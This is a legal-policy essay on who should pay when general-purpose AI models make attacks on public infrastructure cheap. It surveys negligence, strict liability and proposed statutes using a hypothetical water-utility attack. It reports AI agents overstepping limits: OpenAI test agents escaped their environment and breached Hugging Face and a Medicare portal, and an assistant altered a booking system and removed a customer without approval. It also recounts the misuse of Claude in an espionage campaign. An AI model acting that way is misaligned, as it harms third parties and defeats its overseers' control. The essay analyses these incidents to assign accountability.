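# Who Should Be Liable When General-Purpose AI Models Make Attacks on Public Infrastructure Cheap

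## The parties, the kinds of attack and the basic rules of liability

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Anyone who breaks into the computers of a water company or a hospital and does damage owes the victims for their losses, but the victims rarely collect. Attackers hide, work from abroad or have nothing worth seizing, and lawyers call such people judgment-proof. Victims therefore look for somebody else who could have prevented the attack and can pay: the company that sold the faulty software, the utility that kept running it, and now the company that trained the AI model the attacker used.

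That last candidate is new. A general-purpose AI model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that can do many kinds of work, including writing and testing computer code. The strongest models can find and exploit flaws in software, which used to take scarce experts and a lot of time. As the work takes less expertise and time, more people can do it. Andy Piazza studies attackers at Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Piazza examined one AI-assisted campaign and concluded that the technical barrier to such operations "is low and continues to decrease".

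Water, power, health and government systems are a special case because a place usually has only one of each. When a town's water utility stops working, people who never signed a contract with the software seller or the model developer bear the losses. Their claims come under tort law, which covers civil wrongs outside contract. Tort rules differ between countries and between US states, but common-law countries share the basic ideas.

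### From the model to the victim

A model developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek, trains a general-purpose model and decides how to release it. It can keep the model on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet (a hosted model), or publish the trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter them (an open-weight model). The choice matters for liability because a developer that hosts its model can watch for abuse, refuse requests and close accounts. It has none of these controls over copies that other people have downloaded, and it cannot take them back.

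A deployer is a business that builds a model into a product or runs it for its own purposes. Many deployers sell agents, systems in which a model uses tools such as a web browser to carry out a long task without a person approving each step. The deployer decides which tools the agent gets and what it may access, and usually knows who is paying for the account. The user is the person who gives the model its instructions, and an attacker is a user with criminal intent. One organisation can hold several of these roles. When OpenAI's staff ran the company's own agents in the summer of 2026 and the agents broke into other people's systems, OpenAI was the developer, deployer and user.

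The remaining parties would exist even without AI. An infrastructure operator runs a public service such as water, power, hospitals or government systems. It buys programs from software sellers, commercial suppliers that EU law calls manufacturers. Sellers build their products partly from open-source code, which anyone may use for free. A maintainer looks after such code, often unpaid, and usually publishes it under a licence that disclaims any warranty. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 law on the security of digital products, adds the open-source steward. This is an organisation, typically a non-profit foundation, that supports open-source software meant for commercial use without selling it as a manufacturer.

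The parties also include the residents and businesses that depend on the service, and the general public, which pays through taxes or higher bills when nobody else does.

### A person misuses a hosted model

AI can be involved in an attack in three ways, and the likely defendant differs in each. In the most familiar, a person who intends harm uses a model hosted on someone else's servers.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) that a Chinese state-sponsored group had misused Claude. The group posed as a security firm testing defences and aimed Claude at about 30 organisations worldwide, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. The targets included large technology companies, financial institutions,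 chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group breached a small number of them, according to *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025).

A victim is unlikely to collect damages from a group that a foreign state sponsors, but the developer is easy to find. The developer could also see the operation while it was under way, which is how Anthropic detected and stopped it, and it holds records that a court could examine. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, but that figure does not show how much the group could have done without the model, which would have to be measured.

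### A model goes beyond its instructions

In the second kind of event, a user gives a model a lawful task and the model breaks into somebody's system while doing it, though nobody intended a crime.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The system had taken many thousands of actions over a weekend and had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not know who was behind the attack.

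Five days later OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own models. In a later technical report, it said it had been measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It had deliberately switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect what the models could do, and it ran the tests in an environment meant to have no internet connection. From 8 July, agents got out of that environment. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test problems, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of its systems. They ran code on 41 of the processes that handle datasets on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into one other outside service. The research model was responsible for much of the activity.

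OpenAI's report describes the warnings it had. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to the hacking evaluation, and the staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, and OpenAI took that system offline and changed its configuration. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, a day before the escape. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, almost a week after the intrusion had ended, and told Hugging Face the next day. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

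Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A lack of malice makes a criminal case harder, but it is no defence to a claim that a company was careless. A lawsuit over the breach has followed.

A smaller breach had already happened in Australia early on 19 June 2026, local time, when an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to look into public spending on medicine. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another public body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare portal. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026),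 which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that this was an internal agent without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its public models. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal holds non-sensitive information and that there was no evidence the agent had reached personal information when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September.

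The delay in reporting the breach angered the government. OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks after the breach, using a mailbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach about a week later. Both OpenAI, which caused the breach, and Services Australia were slow, and a court dividing the blame for a more damaging incident would have to consider the conduct of each.

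Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that in November Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor. When reporters asked whether OpenAI had escaped criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. A government review had suggested a new offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

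Both breaches began inside a leading laboratory, with safeguards reduced or absent. Ordinary products can have the same problem, even with everyday requests. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cybersecurity agency, highlighted a case of trivial harm in which a private user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had approved neither step, and the assistant could not undo the removal.

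A victim of this second kind of event has one large advantage over a victim of the first, because an identifiable person or company is behind the model. In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, that person or company was rich.

### An attacker runs a downloaded model

Here the attacker downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own computers. Neither the developer nor a deployer can refuse a request, keep a log or close an account, so the developer's last chance to influence events is the decision to publish the model.

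Several 2026 reports come close to this, but none establishes that the attacker was running its own copy of a model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026), the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating work to AI, including DeepSeek's models and other open ones. TeamT5 could not always identify the model. Even when it could, the model's name would not show whether the attacker ran its own copy, because DeepSeek both publishes its weights and sells access to models on its own servers.

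The campaign that Piazza examined leaves the same gap. A Chinese-speaking person in Zhuhai connected a DeepSeek model to an open-source agent program and used it to choose and attack targets in three countries. Unit 42 attributes the confirmed impact to the attacker's manual work. Poireault also reports that the agent's own break-in attempts failed, while the attacker, working by hand, took data from at least one target. The campaign did not fully compromise any target. Neither account establishes whether the attacker used a downloaded copy of the DeepSeek model or the hosted service.

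The cloud security company Sysdig documented a different arrangement, in which an attacker ran an attack tool on a model that somebody else was hosting on an unprotected server. According to Sysdig, such capacity attracts attackers because it is "unmetered and unattributed", meaning that nobody bills them for it or records who used it. In practice this is close to running a private copy, but it differs legally because there is also a server owner, who was careless and can perhaps be found.

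Hugging Face's experience shows how little a victim can learn about the model used in an attack. When it published its disclosure, it had more than 17,000 recorded events to study, but it still could not tell whether the intruder had used a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. It was neither. Hugging Face learned this because OpenAI came forward, which an attacker with criminal intent would not have done.

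### An attack on a town's water utility

An invented case makes it possible to compare the rules of liability on the same facts.

A town's water utility uses a remote-access software product that lets staff operate the pumps and valves from elsewhere. The product contains an open-source library with a flaw. A patch has been available for 20 days, but the utility's system still runs the unpatched version. An attacker buys a coding agent from a deployer, which built it on a model developer's model, and uses the agent to exploit the flaw. The town loses its water supply, the attack causes $50 million in losses, and nobody ever finds the attacker.

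| Loss | Amount | Who suffers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injuries and damaged homes | $5 million | Residents |
| Damaged equipment | $10 million | The water utility |
| Lost business income | $35 million | Businesses without water |

Each remaining party can point to someone else. The developer and the deployer will reply that the attacker lied to them and broke their terms of use. The seller will blame a library that it did not write. The maintainer gave the code away, and a patch was available before the attack. The utility may have a small staff and a good reason to test any change before applying it to the systems that run the pumps. Several of these answers may be true at once, even though $50 million has been lost.

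### What liability is for

Liability has two aims, compensation and deterrence. Compensation moves the loss from a victim who did nothing wrong to somebody who should bear it. Deterrence gives people a reason to prevent harm, since a company that expects to pay for accidents will spend money to avoid them.

Compensation and deterrence can require suing different defendants. If only compensation mattered, the victims in the town would do best to sue whoever has the most money, which is probably the model developer. Deterrence depends on who could have prevented the attack, and the utility or the software seller may have been better placed than the developer to stop this one. The attacker is the right person to punish on any theory, but the threat of a civil judgment does little to deter someone who expects never to face one.

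In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss on the party that can avoid it most cheaply, the "cheapest cost avoider". That party will take a precaution whenever it costs less than the accidents it prevents, and will otherwise pay for the accidents. A court has to decide only who is in the best position to find the ideal precaution, and does not have to work out the precaution itself.

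The idea is hard to apply to the town. The utility could have installed a patch, and the seller could perhaps have delivered updates automatically. The deployer could have checked its customers more carefully, and the developer could have trained its model to refuse more requests, though it would then have refused some honest ones too. Few of the costs of these precautions are public. The developer's precautions would protect every town at once, while the utility's would protect only its own, so a fair comparison has to count more than one attack. Attackers also react to precautions. If a utility patches quickly, an attacker may just move on to the next town, and if one developer's model refuses, the attacker may switch to another developer's.

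Contracts can only partly correct a court's mistake about who should bear a loss. If a court puts the loss on the developer when the deployer could have avoided it at lower cost, the two can agree on a different split next time, because they already do business with each other. The seller and the utility can do the same. But the developer and the utility have no dealings with each other, and the residents deal only with the utility. If a court misplaces a loss between parties who have no dealings, the loss will tend to stay where the court put it.

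### The basic rules

**Negligence** is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The claimant must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and thereby caused the harm. American judges often decide what care was reasonable by comparing costs, following Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Under his formula, reasonable care requires a precaution when B < P × L, where B is its burden, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that installing the patch at once would have cost the utility $40,000, and that waiting 20 days added a 1-in-500 chance of the $50 million loss. The expected harm is $100,000, so the utility should have acted. If the added chance were 1 in 2,000, the expected harm would be $25,000 and waiting would be reasonable. Cheap attacks raise P, so a delay that was reasonable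 when few people could exploit a newly published flaw can become negligent when many can.

**Strict liability** makes defendants liable for harm they cause, whether or not they took reasonable care. The victim still has to prove who caused the harm, but does not have to identify a precaution the defendant should have taken. US law applies the rule to abnormally dangerous activities, which remain seriously risky even when done with reasonable care. Blasting with explosives is the standard example. Because the defendant pays for every accident it causes, it has a reason to consider how much blasting to do and where, questions that negligence claims rarely address.

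**Product liability** makes a manufacturer liable for harm caused by a defect in its product, even if it has no contract with the injured person. American courts recognise defects in manufacture, design and warnings. People often call this strict liability, but in design cases most American courts look for a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger, which brings the test close to negligence. American courts have disagreed about whether software is a product, while the EU's 2024 product liability directive expressly includes it.

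**The economic loss rule** usually bars tort claims for financial losses that don't result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that the rule prevented businesses near Aliso Canyon from recovering income they lost after a gas well leaked for months and thousands of residents moved away. Judges defend the rule by arguing that financial losses spread outwards with no obvious stopping point. In the town example, it would probably defeat the largest claim, the $35 million in lost business income. The rule also weakens deterrence. At the same 1-in-500 chance, a utility that counts only its own $10 million loss and the residents' $5 million has an expected loss of $30,000, so it will not spend $40,000 on a precaution worth $100,000 to the whole town.

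**A superseding cause** is a later act, often a crime, that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability. A defendant in the town's case would argue that the attacker's crime was such an act. The argument is weaker when the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. A landlord who neglects a broken lock on the front door, for example, cannot easily blame the burglar. Software security exists to keep criminals out, so the defence is harder for a seller or an operator to argue. It is easier for a model developer, since its product has many honest uses and the attacker chose a criminal one. In the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches there was no outside criminal to blame.

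**Joint and several liability** lets a victim collect the whole award from any one responsible party, which must then try to recover the others' shares from them. Many American states have restricted the rule, so that in some cases each defendant pays only its own share. Suppose a court puts 60 per cent of the blame on the attacker, 25 per cent on the software seller and 15 per cent on the utility. Under joint and several liability, the blameless residents could collect their full $5 million from the seller alone. If each defendant owes only its share, they get $1.25 million from the seller and $750,000 from the utility, and bear the attacker's $3 million share themselves. The utility's own claim against the seller, for its equipment, would normally be reduced to reflect the utility's fault.

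## Strict liability for model developers

Suppose the developer tested its model before release, trained it to refuse criminal requests and monitored accounts for abuse, as a careful company should, but the attacker still used the model against the town. A negligence claim against the developer would fail, but under strict liability the residents could still win if they proved that the model caused their losses.

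American law does not clearly give them that claim. Ketan Ramakrishnan concludes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only form of tort liability that plainly applies to AI developers now. Two proposals from 2026 would change this by statute, and some scholars think judges could change it without new legislation.

### Why a careful developer should pay

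Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants AI governance to centre on liability. In *The limits of liability* (2024), he points out that developers and their customers take most of the benefit of more capable models, while third parties who had no say bear most of the risk.

Negligence corrects only part of this imbalance, because courts usually examine how a defendant did something and seldom ask whether the defendant should have done it at all. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. The court will consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people. Weil expects courts to treat developers the same way, examining the testing and safeguards but not the decision to train and release a model that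 nobody fully understands.

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, made the general point in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Under negligence, careful people don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they do too much of whatever causes it. Under strict liability, they pay for that harm too.

Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $300 million but cause $400 million of expected harm to strangers, even with every reasonable precaution. Under negligence, a developer that took those precautions would not be liable, so it would release the model and keep the $300 million. Under strict liability it would expect to lose $100 million, so it might hold the model back, offer it only to customers it has checked, or wait for better safeguards. Weil thinks waiting will sometimes be the responsible course, because today's best safeguards may not be good enough.

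The other main argument for strict liability is that negligence is hard to establish. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* that victims cannot prove fault because they cannot see the design, training and safety decisions made inside a few laboratories. Keith Porcaro (2026) adds in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that, under a negligence standard, judges and juries might have to decipher cutting-edge research before deciding what reasonable care was.

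The institute overstates the difficulty when it calls the burden impossible. American claimants can demand a defendant's internal documents, and OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach describes the early warnings its staff received. But such litigation is slow and expensive, and a developer might not publish a similar account of the next breach. Ramakrishnan would ease the problem by keeping the negligence standard but letting a jury infer carelessness from a model's behaviour alone when it closely resembles a crime. This would help Hugging Face more than the town, because in the town's case the model was following a criminal's instructions.

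### Punitive damages for near misses

Under strict liability, a company pays for harm only up to the amount it can afford. Weil gives the example of an AI system that kills a million people. The damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy, so the developer has no financial reason to care whether the death toll would be one million or two million. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sue.

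Weil proposes making developers pay before an uninsurable disaster happens. Courts would award punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's actual loss, when a model does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused such a disaster. In one illustration, an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers and manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer can afford to compensate them, but the system has deceived people against its maker's wishes, and a more capable system might do the same with far worse results. The developer would therefore pay for the risk it took as well as for the injuries.

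The method depends on how many near misses come before each catastrophe. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay at most $10 billion in one case, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If a hundred near misses occur for every catastrophe, $10 billion of punitive damages in each one makes the developer face the full expected cost. If only ten occur, each award would have to be $100 billion, more than the developer and its insurers could pay. Weil accepts this limit, and would consider requiring government approval before release if near misses turned out to be rare.

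The Hugging Face breach resembles the cases Weil has in mind, since nobody asked OpenAI's models to break in. But American law would still restrict punitive damages, which courts usually reserve for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) the US Supreme Court held that few awards of ten or more times the actual damages would be constitutional, and in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the lawsuit. The Court has allowed much higher ratios where the victim in the case could have suffered far more harm, as in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). But the catastrophes that concern Weil would mostly harm people outside the lawsuit. A state legislature could drop the malice requirement, but it could not override the constitutional limits.

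### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

In July 2026 the institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a seven-page template for a state law. It would declare developing, training and releasing frontier models an abnormally dangerous activity and make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm.

**Who is covered.** The bill defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that develops, maintains or controls a frontier model. The figure is in square brackets, so a legislature could choose another. The threshold applies to developers, although the institute's summary describes it as applying to models. A frontier model must work across at least two areas of human thought, such as language and planning, and be capable of causing catastrophic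 harm. A company that has crossed the threshold can therefore also be liable for a smaller model that meets this definition, while a company that reaches similar abilities with less computing is not covered.

**What counts as catastrophic.** There are four triggers:

- the deaths of 100 or more people;
- substantial injury or illness to 500 or more people;
- more than $1 billion in property damage;
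- significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

A single event can meet either of the first two triggers, as can harm that adds up over twelve months across all of one developer's models. Property damage also adds up over twelve months. The infrastructure trigger has no minimum number of victims or dollar amount, so it matters most for attacks on public services.

**Liability and defences.** Liability applies "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent", and the bill lists no affirmative defences. A developer cannot argue that its model acted on its own or contrary to its design. The bill does not expressly address criminal misuse, so a developer sued over the town would argue that the attacker, not the model, caused the harm. The residents could cite the purpose clause, which offers a remedy without proof of "absence of human control". That wording suggests the drafters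 meant to cover attacks directed by a person. A court would have to decide, though one sentence in the bill could have settled the question.

If one developer builds on another's model, both are jointly and severally liable, and whichever pays can recover a share from the other according to how much each contributed to the harm. A developer that publishes its weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes from any copy or derivative for five years after release. The effects of this rule on open release need separate treatment.

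The bill exempts deployers, resellers, cloud hosts, end users, toolmakers and accredited universities, provided no frontier developer in the chain controls them. The exemption applies only to claims under the bill, so the town could still sue the deployer for negligence.

**Contracts.** Developers could not use their terms of service to force victims into arbitration or limit damages. The bill would also void agreements that make a deployer repay the developer. The institute argues that developers use contracts to push liability onto small firms with little ability to test or fix the underlying model. But the ban removes the main way to shift liability when the law puts it on the wrong company. Even if a deployer could have stopped the town's attacker with a simple identity check, the two companies could not agree that the deployer would bear the next such loss.

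Victims could sue individually or as a class within six years of when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it. A state attorney general could also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no cap where the harm involves critical infrastructure. Since liability doesn't depend on fault, the state could seek an uncapped penalty from a developer that had taken every precaution. That goes well beyond making a company pay for the harm it causes, and the institute's stated reasons do not explain it.

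### The CLAIM Act

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. In that respect the draft matches the institute's bill.

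The two proposals address different problems, though. The institute's bill depends on the scale of the disaster. Trahan's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the draft as a way to hold developers accountable for "Harms Caused by Their Agents". That phrase fits the Hugging Face and Medicare breaches well, neither of which was close to a catastrophe in scale. It fits the town's case less well, because a deployer built the agent and a criminal gave it instructions. The town's residents would gain nothing if the final text covered only agents that go beyond their instructions. If it covered every agent built on a developer's model, they would have a claim against the developer however careful it had been.

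A bipartisan Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy instead uses a fault standard that would make developers liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. In *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, Eastland (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House adviser David Sacks think existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Because those laws let victims recover only for negligence, this position offers little to anyone harmed by a careful developer's model.

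### Whether judges could do it without a statute

Porcaro and Weil believe that courts could treat advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity under existing doctrine. Many courts follow the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by judges, lawyers and scholars. Under the *Restatement*, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Claims against developers face difficulties on nearly every part of this test.

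American courts have generally applied strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who make or sell them. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court declined to hold a company strictly liable after a toxic chemical it had shipped leaked from a rail car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner reasoned that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not substances, and that care could have prevented the leak. Handgun cases are closer to AI misuse. In 1983 a federal judge in Louisiana allowed a claim that selling handguns to the public was ultrahazardous, an older term for abnormally dangerous. The appeals court reversed that ruling in *Perkins v. F.I.E. Corp.* (1985), partly because a gun sale does no harm until somebody else misuses the gun.

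The case of a developer that hosts its model is less clear than that of a gun maker. The developer runs the model on its own computers each time a customer sends a request, which is closer to blasting for a client than to selling dynamite. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests, OpenAI was clearly the one using them.

A third party's crime does not always defeat strict liability either. In 1973 thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up, apparently to hide the theft. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), the Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable, because crimes like this are part of what makes storing explosives dangerous. Residents of the town could similarly argue that attackers' lies are part of what makes it dangerous to host a model that can hack.

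The exclusion of common activities is harder to overcome. Weil would define the activity as creating powerful systems that their makers do not understand, which only a few companies do. But the Restatement treats electricity supply as common even where one company provides it, because the wires reach nearly every building. General-purpose models are becoming similarly widespread, with airlines, retailers and banks already deploying agents. Shavell argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) that the exclusion is a mistake because the reasons for strict liability do not weaken when an activity becomes widespread. That is a good argument for changing the rule, but a trial judge in most states would have to apply the existing one.

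Porcaro also concedes that courts have traditionally built the category around injury and property damage, not lost money or stolen data. Most cyberattacks would therefore fall outside it. The attack on the town injured people and damaged equipment, so it would involve the right kind of harm. The residents would find it harder to show that the risk remains when everyone takes care, because the developer would reply that the attack would have failed if the utility had installed the patch.

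Together, these obstacles mean that a victim of misuse is unlikely to win in court. A victim has a better chance if the developer's own agent escapes control and causes physical damage. A legislature that wants strict liability for attacks like the one on the town will have to write it into a statute.

### The coding teacher and the benefits nobody pays for

Ramakrishnan objects to the rule itself, no matter who makes it. A model might teach programming so well that a novice learns to break into someone's cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. Another might make sending e-mail so efficient that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. Both models would be working well, but a general rule of strict liability for misuse would still make the developer pay in both cases. Ramakrishnan expects virtually every court to reject that result. Courts already reject much milder claims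 against ordinary sellers. For instance, they have ruled that car dealers have no duty to check whether their customers hold valid driving licences.

The examples rest on an economic argument that reverses Weil's. Weil holds that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of AI. If so, customers will keep paying for it even when the price includes the cost of accidents, and strict liability will stop only the releases that do more harm than good. Ramakrishnan thinks foundation models also produce large benefits for people who never pay for them. When an engineer uses a model to find and fix a flaw in an open-source library, everyone who runs the library is safer, but the developer collects only what the engineer paid to use the model. A developer that pays for all the harm and receives only part of the benefit may withhold models that would benefit the public overall. Under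 negligence, a court can count benefits to outsiders when it decides whether the developer acted reasonably.

Shavell proposes combining strict liability for the harm with a subsidy for the benefits that the company cannot capture. The earlier example of a release with $300 million in profit and $400 million in expected harm illustrates this under two assumptions about benefits to outsiders.

| | Small benefits to outsiders | Large benefits to outsiders |
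| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefits to outsiders | $50 million | $250 million |
| Net effect on everyone | −$50 million | +$150 million |
| Negligence, developer careful | Releases | Releases |
| Strict liability | Holds back | Holds back |
| Strict liability plus matching subsidy | Holds back | Releases |

Negligence gives the wrong answer when the benefits to outsiders are small, and strict liability alone does when they are large. Only strict liability combined with a subsidy is right in both cases, and it works only if the government can estimate the benefits and is willing to pay for them. This is a serious weakness because people disagree about the size of the benefits. A jury weighing reasonable care would have to make a similar estimate, though, with less expertise and after a disaster. Weil recommends prizes and subsidies, but for safety research rather than for benefits to outsiders.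 The institute's bill contains no subsidy, so it would have the full effect that worries Ramakrishnan.

Its supporters can answer that it applies only to catastrophes, and the emptied wallet would not come close to any of the four triggers. Weil would also limit strict liability to foreseeable harms that arise from the inherent danger of building such systems, and harm from a good programming lesson hardly fits that description. These limits exclude cases like the wallet, but the same student could use the same lessons to shut down a power grid. The developer would then face unlimited liability under the institute's bill for a lesson it had good reason to give.

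Weil partly answers this objection by distinguishing AI from guns. Nobody can make a gun that works for home defence but not for murder, but developers can build safeguards against misuse into a model. The distinction is sound for many kinds of misuse, but it is weakest in computer security, where attackers and the people who repair flaws use the same skill to find them. A developer can check who is asking, but it cannot easily remove the skill's dangerous uses without also removing its safe ones.

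### The attack on the town

If a court did accept that hosting the model was abnormally dangerous under the common law, the residents could recover their $5 million from the developer without proving fault. The utility could claim its $10 million, less a share for its delay in installing the patch. The economic loss rule would probably still bar the businesses' $35 million claim, because strict liability removes the need to prove fault but doesn't change which kinds of loss are recoverable. The developer would then pay at most $15 million of the $50 million.

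The institute's bill might require it to pay more, or nothing, depending on the infrastructure trigger.

| Trigger | The attack on the town |
| --- | --- |
| 100 or more deaths | No deaths |
| 500 or more people with substantial injuries | Almost certainly not met, as injuries and damaged homes come to $5 million |
| More than $1 billion in property damage over twelve months | Less than $15 million; it would take at least 67 such attacks in a year |
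| Significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Open to dispute |

The bill uses the definition of critical infrastructure from the USA PATRIOT Act, a 2001 federal security law. That definition covers systems so vital to the United States that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health and safety. The bill adds anything whose disruption would have such an effect on the state. The developer would argue that one town's water supply is not vital to a whole state. If the judge agreed, the residents would get nothing under the bill. Otherwise, the businesses could also try to claim their $35 million, because the bill makes the developer liable for "all catastrophic harm" and does not mention purely financial losses.

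The bill also doesn't address carelessness by a victim, which matters for the utility's incentives. The utility's expected loss of $30,000 was already too small to justify the $40,000 patch. If the developer had to replace the damaged equipment in full, the utility's expected loss would fall to $10,000, giving it even less reason to install the patch. Reducing the utility's award by its share of the blame would restore some of that incentive, and the Restatement already provides for this in claims over abnormally dangerous activities. The institute could add the same rule to its bill in one sentence.

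## Liability for developers who fail to take reasonable care

Under current American law, the town's residents would probably have to show that the model developer was at fault. A negligence claim would concern the company's conduct, such as how it tested the model and whom it let use it, while a product liability claim would concern defects in the model's design or warnings. Negligence law certainly covers AI developers, but courts are still deciding whether product liability law does.

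### Why negligence suits a model with many uses

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main form of liability for developers, partly because it covers carelessness in testing a model, guarding its weights, running it internally, publishing it for free or giving an untrustworthy customer special access. Other kinds of liability do not cover all of these.

Negligence also lets a court weigh the benefits of a particular decision, such as how freely a model answers a certain kind of question. If a developer must pay whenever somebody harms themselves using a model's answer about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine, it will train the model to refuse such questions far too often. A developer that pays only when letting the model answer was unjustified has much less reason to train it that way.

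Ramakrishnan makes the same argument against Shavell's proposal to combine strict liability with a subsidy. A subsidy might persuade a company to release a model, but each refusal would still spare the company a possible claim without reducing its subsidy. The developer would therefore still prefer the model to refuse a request for code that was probably harmless but that an attacker could also use. To change that, the government would have to pay for particular abilities in particular circumstances, and Ramakrishnan doubts that any legislature will design such a scheme.

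The argument depends on juries being able to tell justified decisions from unjustified ones. Ramakrishnan accepts that juries will make mistakes, and that fear of those mistakes and of legal costs will make even careful developers too cautious. He relies on judges to dismiss weak claims before trial.

He also disputes Weil's view that negligence law cannot cover the decision to release a model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, releasing a model whose dangers the developer cannot control could itself be careless. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer argued that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions.

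He is right that the law allows such a claim, but it would be hard to win. A jury is unlikely to conclude that nobody should use a model that millions of people find useful. It could more easily decide that the developer should have released the model to fewer people at first, or limited some of its abilities to vetted customers.

### When a model acts like a criminal

Ramakrishnan thinks the economic loss rule, which limits negligence claims, leaves a gap when a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it. Suppose a developer carelessly fails to test its sales agent, and the agent defrauds a customer. The law does not treat the agent as a person who can commit fraud, and the developer had no duty to protect the customer from losing money. He compares the customer to someone who loses money on market tips from a famous share trader's escaped parrot. Neither would have a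 claim under existing rules.

He would close the gap with a new duty to take care not to create and release agents whose actions would be crimes or intentional torts if a human performed them. He keeps the duty this specific because, if everyone had a duty to avoid helping others commit fraud, a programming teacher could face a lawsuit whenever a pupil turned to crime.

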